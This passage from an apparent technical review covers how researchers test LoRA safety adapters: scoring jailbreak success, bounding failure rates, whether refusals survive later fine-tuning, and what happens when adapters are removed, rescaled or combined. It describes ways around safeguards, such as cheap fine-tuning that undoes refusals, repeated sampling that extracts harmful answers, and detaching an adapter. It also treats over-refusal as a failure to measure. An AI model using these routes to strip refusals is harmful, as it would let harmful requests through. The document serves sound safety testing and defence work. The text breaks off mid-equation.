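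Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same attacks in several ways. For an attack that uses less common languages, phrase matching put the success rate at 96.0%, a trained classifier at 62.7%, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's criteria at 2.7%. Many of the answers were useless rather than harmful. Of 50 that the researchers read, 31 just translated the request back into English. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each request produced four answers and the scorers chose among them differently. On another attack, the order reversed, with the classifier putting the success rate at 0% and the Qwen3 model at 37.3%.

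Harm scores that count words can even get the order backwards. In an example from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a polite refusal scores 30 because it contains "harm", "illegal" and "address", while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. Phrase matching and Llama Guard disagreed on about 11% of the answers that Lee and colleagues scored. Changing only the judging model can move the attack success rate by up to 82 percentage points, according to Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*

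Human labels give some idea of which scorers to trust. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on 400 human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. It splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT's criteria reached 89.5% agreement and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

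A false alarm rate of 5.8% would produce about 18 false alarms in 310 refusals, which is far too many for testing whether failures are below 1%. Plain refusals are probably easier to score than the answers in Mu's data, but someone should still read every flagged answer. Adding more judging models is no substitute for this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such models on answers that another scorer had already flagged, and they agreed with human labels little more often than chance. Averaging their scores didn't fix this. These cases were unusually hard, but a safety result with few failures depends on such cases.

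Over-refusal needs its own scorer because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful for a harm classifier to detect. On fine-tuned Gemma models, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard usually measured less over-refusal than phrase matching did. Some answers also sound cooperative without helping. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) introduced a stricter judge to catch these and measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The stricter judge reached 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the classifier WildGuard and 0.48 for the judge the paper used on harmful prompts.

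### Safety scores depend on ability

A safety score means little if the model can no longer write a sensible answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested this with task adapters in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They trained four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using ranks 16 and 64 and adapting either the query and value matrices or all linear layers. They kept α equal to the rank, so the multiplier was always 1. After each of five epochs, they measured harmful answers to 1,840 harmful questions, the coherence of the text, and accuracy on the four tasks with checkable answers.

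Two of the datasets require single-letter or single-word answers. Models trained on them began to answer harmful questions the same way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. After training on ARC, a set of school science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B had a harmful-answer rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of the increase probably came from lost coherence rather than willingness to help with harm.

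Even when the text was coherent, the conclusion about safety could depend on the measure used. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful answers, but SORRY-Bench's judge detected more compliance. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts from BeaverTails.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report only the average and spread across ranks and layers, so their study doesn't show which rank is safer. They propose choosing settings by accuracy on the intended task and then comparing safety. They applied this approach to SafeLoRA, which projects an adapter onto the directions that safety training changed. On Llama-3.2-1B trained on science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version lowered harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0% but also lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 46.3%.

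A harm scorer may pass a garbled answer as safe, which could make a safety adapter look more reliable than it is. Incoherent answers therefore belong in a separate category.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts of some kind. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

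p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails on none of n test prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n. A model with no failures on Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 310 StrongREJECT prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.96%.

| Prompts, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 310 | 0.96% |
| 440 | 0.68% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
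| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Showing a failure rate below 0.1% thus takes about 2,995 prompts without a failure. A model that fails on one prompt in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would fail this test 78% of the time. A developer can instead test about 4,740 prompts and allow one failure, or about 6,300 and allow two, with the same confidence.

Small differences in attack success need similar caution. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that their method lowered attack success on a Llama model to 1.73%, below the original model's 2.69%. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, those rates correspond to 9 and 14 successful attacks. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.8–3.3% and 1.5–4.5%, overlap, so the method may not have made the model safer than the original. They used one training seed and scored responses by phrase matching, which they acknowledge can't assess actual harm.

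The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. MultiJail has 3,150 prompts but only 315 separate requests, and a model that mishandles a request in one language is more likely to mishandle it in another. The effective number of prompts is therefore between 315 and 3,150.

Above all, the bound covers only prompts like those sampled. An attacker keeps changing prompts until one works. A jailbreak that makes up one in a million possible prompts would almost never appear in a random test, but one person can find it and share it. Testing against attackers requires a deliberate search for failures, and a search that finds none doesn't give a comparable bound.

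Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get past a model's refusals. If each attempt has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1%, 90 attempts give a 60% chance. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one answer per request, their Qwen3 scorer flagged no failures. With 100 answers per request, it flagged at least one failure for half of the requests. The researchers also read the answers informally and put the figure at 42%.

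### Repeated answers and training seeds

Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each prompt from each model, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Depending on the model, the judged decision on whether to refuse changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Some of this was noise in the judging, since two judging models agreed on only 89.1% of answers. But even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, Qwen2.5-7B's five answers were identical for only 18% of prompts, probably because of GPU rounding differences.

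Larsen recommends sampling between one and ten answers per prompt, depending on temperature, to recover the majority decision. The majority is the wrong target for safety because a prompt that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 counts as refused, even though one user in 20 gets a harmful answer.

Training adds randomness too, through the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained five adapters per setting, changing only the seed. The largest gap was in a Llama-3.2-1B model after four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of the answers accounts for part of this gap. These adapters were trained on ordinary instructions, and safety adapters may vary less, but comparing two ranks with one seed each can't separate an effect of rank from random variation.

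A developer with one finished adapter can test that file directly. They need to train with several seeds if they want to make a claim about the recipe, such as "rank 1 is enough", or if they expect to retrain. Five passing runs are still limited evidence, because the formula then gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of future runs that would fail.

### An acceptance test

The test has to use the same numerical precision as the deployed model. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and Fraser and colleagues cite work in which 2-bit storage made models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit storage did.

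1. Fix the exact combination to be deployed: the base model, every adapter and its scale, the numerical precision, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Any later change requires a new test.
2. Set the limits before testing. These are the highest acceptable failure rate for each kind of harmful prompt, the highest acceptable over-refusal rate, and the largest acceptable loss of ability compared with the base model.
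3. Work out how many prompts each limit requires. With no failures allowed, a limit of 1% takes 299 prompts and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.
4. Run the base model and the full combination on the same prompts, with several answers to each at the deployment temperature. Count a harmful prompt as failed if any of its answers is harmful.
5. Score the answers with a judging model, then read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. Count incoherent answers separately.
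6. Accept the combination only if the upper bound on each failure rate, not just the observed rate, is below its limit, and over-refusal and ability are within theirs.

If the combination fails and the developer trains another adapter, the next test needs fresh prompts and preferably a stricter confidence level. Among ten adapters whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck.

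## Testing whether the safety survives further fine-tuning

An adapter passes the acceptance test with one exact set of weights, but customers then fine-tune the model for their own work and developers keep updating it. Whether the refusals survive depends partly on which weights this later training can change.

### Which weights can change

Suppose a developer has trained a safety adapter, with matrices A and B, for a base model with weights W. Someone can train the result further in three ways.

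| Later training | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More training of the safety adapter itself | A and B | W |
| Merging, then full fine-tuning | Every weight | Nothing |
| A new adapter beside the frozen safety adapter | The new adapter's matrices, A′ and B′ | W, A and B |

Training the safety adapter further looks the riskiest, because the only weights being updated are those that encode the refusals. A rank-1 adapter has just one row and one column for each weight matrix it adapts, so it can learn a new task only by changing them.

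After the safety adapter is merged into the model, nothing in the weights marks which part came from it. Full fine-tuning can store a new task in billions of other weights, but it can also change the safety part.

Freezing the safety adapter protects the file but not the behaviour. With a new adapter beside it, a layer computes

Wx + (α/r)BAx + (α′/r′)B′A′x

If the new adapter covers the same matrices as the safety adapter and has at least the same rank, training could in principle make its update the exact negative of the safety adapter's. The safety adapter would then be intact but have no effect. A new adapter on other matrices can still change the activations that reach the safety adapter, or the layers that act on its output. The main benefit of freezing the safety adapter is that anyone with both files can remove the new adapter and get the tested model back.

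Developers may also merge the safety adapter into the base model and then train a new adapter on the merged model. Apart from rounding, this is the same as training the new adapter beside a frozen safety adapter, since the trainable weights and the outputs are identical.

Most published experiments start from chat models whose developers trained in the safety behaviour before release. Researchers then train a new adapter or all the weights, so the experiments resemble the frozen and merged cases. They provide little evidence about what happens when a safety adapter is itself trained further.

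### How much safety later training removes

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed early on that heavy investment in refusals doesn't make them hard to remove. Meta had put a lot of work into this model's safety, and the original version refused 744 of the paper's 783 harmful questions. After adapter training that cost less than $200, it refused 5, and its MMLU score rose from 62% to 63%.

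Lermen and colleagues suggested a modest goal for future research of guaranteeing that a model's safety withstands adapter training up to a certain rank. None of the defences described below provides such a guarantee.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LLaVA models, which take images as well as text, gave more harmful answers when fine-tuned through adapters than when fully fine-tuned on the same data. This happened even though an adapter changes far fewer weights. The data contained some harmful examples, and without them the two methods gave similar results. The paper's explanation is that adapters learn more effectively from a small amount of data, including a small amount of harmful data.

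Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, made the same comparison on two text models. A judging model rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Before the later training, the average ratings were 1.24 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.11 for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Later training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, adapter | Llama, full | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
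| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 ordinary instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Reckless tips about money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Wrong answers to medical questions | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning with adapters damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did in both models when the data was openly harmful, but less in five of the six comparisons when the data was harmless. This fits the idea that adapters learn small datasets more thoroughly, although the learning rates chosen for each method could also explain part of the difference.

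Fine-tuning on a hundred school mathematics problems made Qwen's answers much more harmful, but adapter training on the same problems left Llama's score essentially unchanged. So a developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

With preference training, the gap between using an adapter and full fine-tuning can be large. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success on Llama-3.1-8B at 84.56% after training through an adapter and 63.33% after full fine-tuning.

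Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried fine-tuning on several harmless datasets with different settings, found the effect on safety inconsistent, and added harmful examples to get a reliable effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage, but that harmless data did much more when it trained a model to answer requests it had previously refused. Checking customers' data for harmful content is therefore not enough, and training meant to reduce over-refusal needs a full safety test afterwards.

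Refusal also seems more vulnerable to further fine-tuning than some other trained behaviours. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured how far task training moved the directions for several concepts in a model's activations. The directions for refusal and power-seeking moved substantially, while those for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable. When supervised training included a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, the size of the shift fell between those from plain supervised training and reinforcement learning. Such a penalty should reduce the shift, so reinforcement learning presumably moved the directions least.

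### Why unrelated training weakens refusal

A model has billions of weights, and refusal appears to depend on a small part of them. If fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset changed the weights in a random direction, it would barely affect that part. For example, if refusal were sensitive to 1,000 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, only about one three-millionth of the update's squared size would lie in those directions. Real fine-tuning does much more damage, and researchers have proposed several reasons why.

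Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, attribute the loss of safety under further fine-tuning to a few sensitive directions in the safety update. They trained Llama-2-7B to prefer safe answers and then subtracted its earlier weights from its new ones. Keeping only the six strongest components of this difference in each matrix brought attack success within one percentage point of the full update's. This is evidence that a small rank is enough for direct harmful requests, although extracting six components from a finished update may be easier than training a rank-6 adapter.

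They next fine-tuned the safe models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this, no attack on the test prompts had succeeded against any of the models. Afterwards, 33% of attacks succeeded against the model with 22,500 safety examples, and 15% against the one with 65,600. Another table in the same paper gives 47% and 11% for what seems to be the same comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both tables the model with more safety examples stayed safer. Two models can therefore score equally well on a safety test and still differ greatly in how well their safety survives further fine-tuning.

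To link the damage to the sensitive directions, Perin and colleagues measured what share of the total weight change lay in them. The share always fell after the mathematics training, and it fell most in the models that lost the most safety. But this can't establish that the training damaged the sensitive directions, because an update that never touches them would also lower their share. For example, if the safety update has size 10, with 6 of it in the sensitive directions, their share is 0.6. Adding an unrelated update of size 5, at right angles to all of it, raises the total to √125, or about 11.2, and lowers the share to 0.54.

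Springer and colleagues explain how an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still end up changing them. Each training step follows the slope of the new task's loss, and the slope changes as the weights move. If it turns towards the sensitive directions, the path bends into them. Early in training, the distance moved along these directions then grows as γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the path bends. Safety falls with the square of that distance, at a rate λ that depends on how sensitive the directions are, so

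loss of safety ∝ λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. If the update overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, the distance would grow in proportion to t, and doubling the time would only multiply the loss by 4. The fourth-power growth could explain why safety sometimes holds for a while and then collapses quickly. It is also an argument against defences that find the sensitive directions once, before training, and keep only the first steps away from them.

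The curvature theory is plausible but hasn't been tested directly, because it depends on γ, which Springer and colleagues couldn't measure because it takes too much computation. They instead measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but it didn't clearly predict damage from adapters. It also doesn't show whether an update bent into the sensitive directions or overlapped with them from the start.

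Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, suggest that because safety training is so much shorter than pre-training, it makes only a shallow change to a much more established pattern, and later training tends to pull the model back towards that pattern. They defined a direction from the safe model's activations towards its earlier state and compared it with the changes caused by later harmless training. The cosine similarity was 0.43 after one step and 0.65 after 20.

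Blocking movement in this direction reduced harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little effect on the new task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. But Poppi and Lukas don't claim to have found a unique safety direction. For a safety adapter, a similar direction should be easy to estimate by comparing the model's activations with and without the adapter.

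If later training only partly reverses the effects of safety training, what remains should make safety faster to relearn. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives this effect from theory, and it fits the earlier finding that a single refusal can restore much of a damaged model's safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six training methods on four models and found that direct preference optimisation restored safety best, but a different method weakened it most. Direct preference optimisation also made the models less useful.

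### Strengthening the safety before release

The LoX method enlarges the strongest part of the safety update before anyone else trains the model. The developer adds a multiple of the update's strongest pieces to each of the safe model's matrices, which requires no training. In their main experiments, Perin and colleagues added 1.25 times the six strongest pieces, which made those pieces 2.25 times as strong.

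These are their results for the Llama-2 model with 65,600 safety examples:

| Later training | Attack success, without LoX | Attack success, with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Pure Bad (openly harmful) | 63% | 9% |
| Identity Shifting (a published attack) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The model still learned mathematics almost as well, with an accuracy of 36.5% instead of 37.1%.

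In the earlier example, the model refuses when its activation along a refusal direction exceeds 5, and a safety adapter raises the activation for a harmful request from 4 to 6. If later training lowers it by 2, the model answers again. Making the adapter 2.25 times as strong raises the activation to 8.5, so the same drop leaves it at 6.5 and the model still refuses. But a harmless request that looks harmful might start at 3. The original adapter raises it to 4, and the model answers, while the stronger adapter raises it to 5.25, and the model refuses.

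LoX was much less reliable in other settings. On the Llama-2 model with less safety training, it raised the success rate of the identity attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral-7B, it lowered attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only three points, to 66% or 77% depending on the amount of safety training. One Mistral model produced nonsense when LoX was applied at the usual strength, so the researchers had to reduce the strength. With a high learning rate on the mathematics data, LoX gave no benefit. Training longer on Dolly at a higher learning rate made the model more helpful, but attack success reached 33% even with LoX, compared with 60% without it.

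LoX only requires the strongest directions of the safety update to matter for safety. These directions can matter for other abilities too, so safety doesn't need a subspace of its own. This overlap would also explain why strengthening the directions too much ruins the model's text.

For a safety adapter of rank six or less, applying LoX with these settings is the same as multiplying the whole adapter by 2.25. Developers can therefore try it by changing one number, but they have to repeat the tests for over-refusal and incoherent answers.

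A developer who controls the later training can more simply mix some safety examples into the customer's data. In the same experiments, this cut attack success to 0% on Dolly and 4% on Alpaca, better than LoX did. But it left attack success at 57% on the openly harmful data, and a customer who trains the model elsewhere can leave the safety examples out.

### Filtering the customer's update

Other defences correct the task adapter. Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, works on an adapter after training. For each matrix, the developer subtracts the weights before safety training from the safe weights to get a difference V. The method then multiplies the task update ΔW by a matrix built from V:

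C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Safe LoRA replaces the task update ΔW with CΔW only if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold. Hsu and colleagues found that about 11% of layers needed correction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training on 100 harmful examples, the corrected Llama-2 model had a harmfulness score of 1.06 on a scale of 1 to 5.

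Part of this success may come from making the task update smaller. Multiplying by C selects directions and also rescales them, on average by ‖V‖ divided by the number of directions. If ‖V‖ were 10 and V were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, C would shrink every update to about 0.2% of its size, effectively switching off the task adapter in the selected layers. Testing whether the choice of directions matters would require comparing Safe LoRA with shrinking the same layers' updates by the same amount.

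CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, makes a gentler correction and needs no threshold:

1. Compute V as in Safe LoRA, and find the main input and output directions that together account for most of its size.
2. Split the task update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie in these directions.
3. Keep the block that lies in them on both sides.
4. Multiply each other block by 1/(1 + E/E_ref), where E is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the kept block plus 5% of the total.
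5. Convert the result back into an adapter of the original rank.

For example, suppose the kept block has 20% of the squared size and the others have 30%, 10% and 40%. Then E_ref is 25%, and the method multiplies the other blocks by 0.45, 0.71 and 0.38, so the largest block shrinks most.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adapter while it trains. The developer first runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and records each adapted matrix's outputs. The strongest directions of these outputs form a matrix U, and the safety module is C = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This fixed module removes anything the adapter would add along those directions. Because the restriction makes training harder, SaLoRA also uses some of the customer's data to choose the adapter's starting values.

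SaLoRA was motivated by tests of simple classifiers that separated harmful from harmless examples using the original model's activations. After ordinary adapter training, their accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. But Lee and colleagues found that such classifiers still tended to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones in damaged models. Both results can be true if training shifts all the scores downwards, because a fixed cut-off would then misclassify many prompts even though the harmful ones still score higher.

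SaLoRA restricts what an adapter adds to a matrix's output, but adapters in earlier layers can still change the matrix's input, and the frozen weights pass that change on to the output.

GuardSpace, introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), restricts the adapter's input instead. It removes every input direction that a sample of harmful prompts uses, so changes to the adapter don't affect those prompts. When this holds in every layer, the model processes the sampled prompts the same way however long training continues. The curvature argument therefore doesn't apply to them, but other harmful prompts may use directions that the sample missed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, GuardSpace's average harmful score was 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, an earlier defence, and its mathematical accuracy was two points higher.

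Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested three of these methods on the same 19,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful examples. The training was meant to improve instruction following, which IFEval measures.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| None | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
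| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma and not at all on Llama, while SaLoRA gave some protection on Llama and none on Gemma. CSULoRA protected both models, but on Llama it lost about 40% of the improvement in following instructions. The comparison may favour CSULoRA because the researchers used default settings for the other methods, such as giving SaLoRA 64 safety examples instead of about 300. They also didn't test whether shrinking the whole adapter would work as well as CSULoRA.

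### The defences disagree about which directions are dangerous

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA treat the directions of the original safety update as safe, and reduce the parts of a task adapter's update that lie outside them. SaLoRA prevents the adapter from writing to directions that matter for safety. These two approaches constrain the adapter in nearly opposite ways, though the first measures its directions from weights and the second from outputs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed in *AsFT* that changes at right angles to the safety update quickly damage safety, which supports the first approach.

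Yet the most obviously damaging change is −V, which exactly undoes the safety training and lies entirely within the directions of V. CSULoRA would keep nearly all of it, and Safe LoRA would probably leave it unchanged because −V is so similar to its own projection. The risk is realistic if later training tends to move models back towards their earlier state, as Poppi and Lukas found.

Keeping updates out of these directions also blocks some of what the customer wants the model to learn, because the directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. No choice of directions separates the two cleanly. The good results in the table may depend on the particular model and data, or on how much the method shrinks the update.

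Safe LoRA and CSULoRA would be especially awkward to use for protecting a low-rank safety adapter. V would then be (α/r)BA, so a rank-1 adapter would leave only one safe direction on each side of the matrix. An exact projection onto it would remove almost all of an unrelated task update but let through an update that cancelled the safety adapter.

Springer and colleagues' theory suggests taking curvature into account. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) does this to repair a model after fine-tuning, using second-order information to make harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the new task. The paper reports fewer harmful answers across several model families. Because the repair comes after fine-tuning, it only helps someone who still controls the model and wants it to be safe.

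### Adapter-installed against fully tuned safety

None of these studies installs the same safety behaviour once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning, then gives both models the same later training. The comparison matters because there are reasonable arguments for either method's safety behaviour surviving better.

Safety behaviour trained into an adapter might be more fragile than behaviour from full fine-tuning because an adapter changes the model less, so later training could reverse the change sooner. Its refusals also depend on few directions, which a new adapter could cancel with a small update. On the other hand, training on a harmless task might be less likely to disturb a few directions than the many that full fine-tuning uses. An adapter trained with a high multiplier could also be stronger in those directions than a fully fine-tuned model.

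To test whether the safety survives further fine-tuning, researchers could start with one model with little safety training and use the same data to teach it to refuse in three ways: full fine-tuning, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-16 adapter. They would choose checkpoints with similar rates of harmful answers and over-refusal, and merge each adapter into its model's weights so that all three models have the same structure.

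Each model would then get the same later training, once through a new rank-16 adapter and once through full fine-tuning. The three datasets should be a harmless task, the same task with a few harmful examples, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Three kinds of safety training, two kinds of later training, three datasets and five seeds make 90 runs. Another 30 runs could train the two safety adapters further without merging them, since evidence on that case is missing.

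The researchers should compare the models at the same accuracy on the new task, because a model that has learned less of that task has usually lost less safety. They should also give the original model, which lacks the added refusals, the same later training. If its harmful answers increase by as much as those of the safe models, the later training is doing more than undoing the added refusals. Finally, they should compare the sizes of the three safety updates, because a difference due to size could otherwise look like an effect of rank.

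### Testing one adapter

A developer who offers fine-tuning doesn't need to wait for that experiment. They can stop customers from training the safety adapter itself, then test it with the kinds of fine-tuning customers are likely to do. The trial datasets should include typical harmless tasks, a task with a few harmful examples mixed in, and data meant to reduce over-refusal. The developer should train on each dataset at several learning rates, including the highest one customers can choose, because a defence that works at a low rate may fail at a higher one.

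The developer should repeat the safety test after every epoch, since damage doesn't always increase steadily. In one of Perin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model with LoX was no safer than the one without it after the first and sixth epochs, and less safe after the second. The developer should judge the adapter by the least safe checkpoint that a customer could plausibly deploy. If that checkpoint gives more harmful answers than the limit allows, the developer can restrict the training options, mix in safety examples or try a stronger adapter, and then repeat the trials.

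Passing these trials is evidence that the safety behaviour survives fine-tuning by ordinary customers using the tested settings, but not by people who download the weights. Those people can choose any data, rank and learning rate, and keep training until the refusals are gone.

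## Removing, rescaling and combining adapters

A safety adapter that passes every test can still be missing, weakened or counteracted in use, because whoever runs the model can detach it, change its strength or load another adapter beside it without further training.

### Removing an adapter

A layer with a separate adapter computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, and training the adapter leaves W unchanged. Detaching the adapter removes the second term, so the layer computes Wx, as it did in the base model. This is true at every rank, however good the safety training was.

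Anyone who has the adapter file can also undo a merge:

W' − (α/r)BA = W

In practice, subtracting a merged adapter restores the original weights only approximately, because of rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Merging and subtracting both round to the nearest value, so a weight of 0.02 may end up off by up to 0.6%. Rounding can also erase part of the adapter during the merge, because a change of less than 0.00006 to that weight disappears. A merged model therefore needs its own safety test.

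Subtraction also removes only the adapter. If a developer merged the adapter and then trained every weight on a new task, subtracting the adapter leaves the original weights W plus the later changes, a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

Detaching the refusal adapter that Mou and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raises attack success on WildJailbreak from 7.80% back to 40.05% of 2,000 attempts. The model still refuses more than half of the attempts because its original safety training is part of the base weights W.

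Full fine-tuning brought the same model down to 0.05% and left no separate file to detach. That offers little protection against someone who can choose which model to run. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeGene* that the Qwen2.5 models are released under the open Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download the original, with its 40.05%, without modifying the safer version.

Keeping the adapter in a separate file matters more when the base model is private, when someone might leave the adapter out by mistake, or when the model has learned something else worth keeping. If one round of full fine-tuning taught a model both medicine and refusals, going back to the public base loses both. With two adapters, a user can remove the refusal adapter and keep the medical one.

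### Changing the strength

A single number s can set the strength of an adapter:

W + s(α/r)BA

Scaling the adapter by s = 0 gives the base model, and s = 1 gives the model the developer trained. Values in between weaken the adapter, and values above 1 strengthen it, which is the effect LoX relies on. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) also found that scaling a safety update beyond its trained size could make a model safer.

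The strength can also change by accident. If a developer trains a rank-16 adapter with a scaling factor of α/√rank, but the software that loads it uses α/rank, the adapter runs at a quarter of its intended strength.

The update to each matrix is proportional to the strength s, but refusal does not have to be. In the earlier invented example, a model refuses when its activation along a refusal direction exceeds 5, a harmful request produces an activation of 4, and the adapter adds 2. At strength s the activation is 4 + 2s, so the model refuses only when s is above 0.5. A request that starts at 4.8 is refused when s is above 0.1, and one that starts at 3.2 when s is above 0.9. Across many requests, the refusal rate rises gradually with s if the starting activations are evenly spread, and abruptly if they are bunched together.

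As steering gets stronger, refusal rates have changed smoothly in some experiments and irregularly in others. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) strengthened a refusal direction in three models that take images as well as text, and refusals typically rose smoothly. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two Qwen3 models refused unsafe requests most often at a steering strength of about 0.3 to 0.5. At higher strengths their refusal rate collapsed to nearly zero, probably because the steering disrupted their reasoning. Both studies changed activations directly, so they are only indirect evidence about adapters.

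*LARA* (2026) rescaled adapters of its own design and measured how well the model predicted text. The score moved steadily from the base model's value to the trained model's, but the paper doesn't claim that the settings in between are useful. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) provides the closest evidence for safety adapters. At every strength tested, its adapters balanced safety and over-refusal better than steering along a refusal direction did against attacks spread over several turns. A company could therefore raise the strength for a suspicious conversation and accept more needless refusals there. *CLEAR* (2026) sets the strength separately for each prompt.

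Every available setting needs testing, because a safe result at full strength doesn't guarantee one at half strength. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) tests its adapters, which were not trained for safety, at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It then picks the highest strength for which the upper confidence bound on a measure of regression is 10% or less at that strength and all lower ones. This rule chose full strength in 17 of 24 trials. On average it did only 0.38 points better than always using 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance.

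### Adding a task adapter

A company might keep one base model and switch between a medical adapter, a legal adapter and a safety adapter. If its software runs one adapter at a time, switching to the medical adapter also turns the safety adapter off. To have both, the software must add them:

W + ΔW_safety + ΔW_task

Each ΔW here is an adapter's full update, (α/r)BA. The sum is easy to compute, but the behaviour of the result can differ from what either adapter produces alone. Here is a toy example with invented scores for one harmful request, where the model refuses if the score exceeds 5:

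| Toy example | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | Answers |
| Base and safety adapter | 4 + 2 = 6 | Refuses |
| Base and task adapter | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | Answers |
| Base and both adapters | 4 + 2 − 1.5 = 4.5 | Answers |

The safety adapter passes its test because the model now refuses the request. The task adapter passes a test for added harm because the base model already answered that request. The combination fails because the task adapter removes more than the safety adapter's margin of 1.

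In this example the two effects simply add up. In a real model they may not, because one layer's output is the next layer's input. Take two layers with no nonlinear step between them, with safety updates S₁ and S₂ and task updates T₁ and T₂. The output is

(W₂ + S₂ + T₂)(W₁ + S₁ + T₁)x

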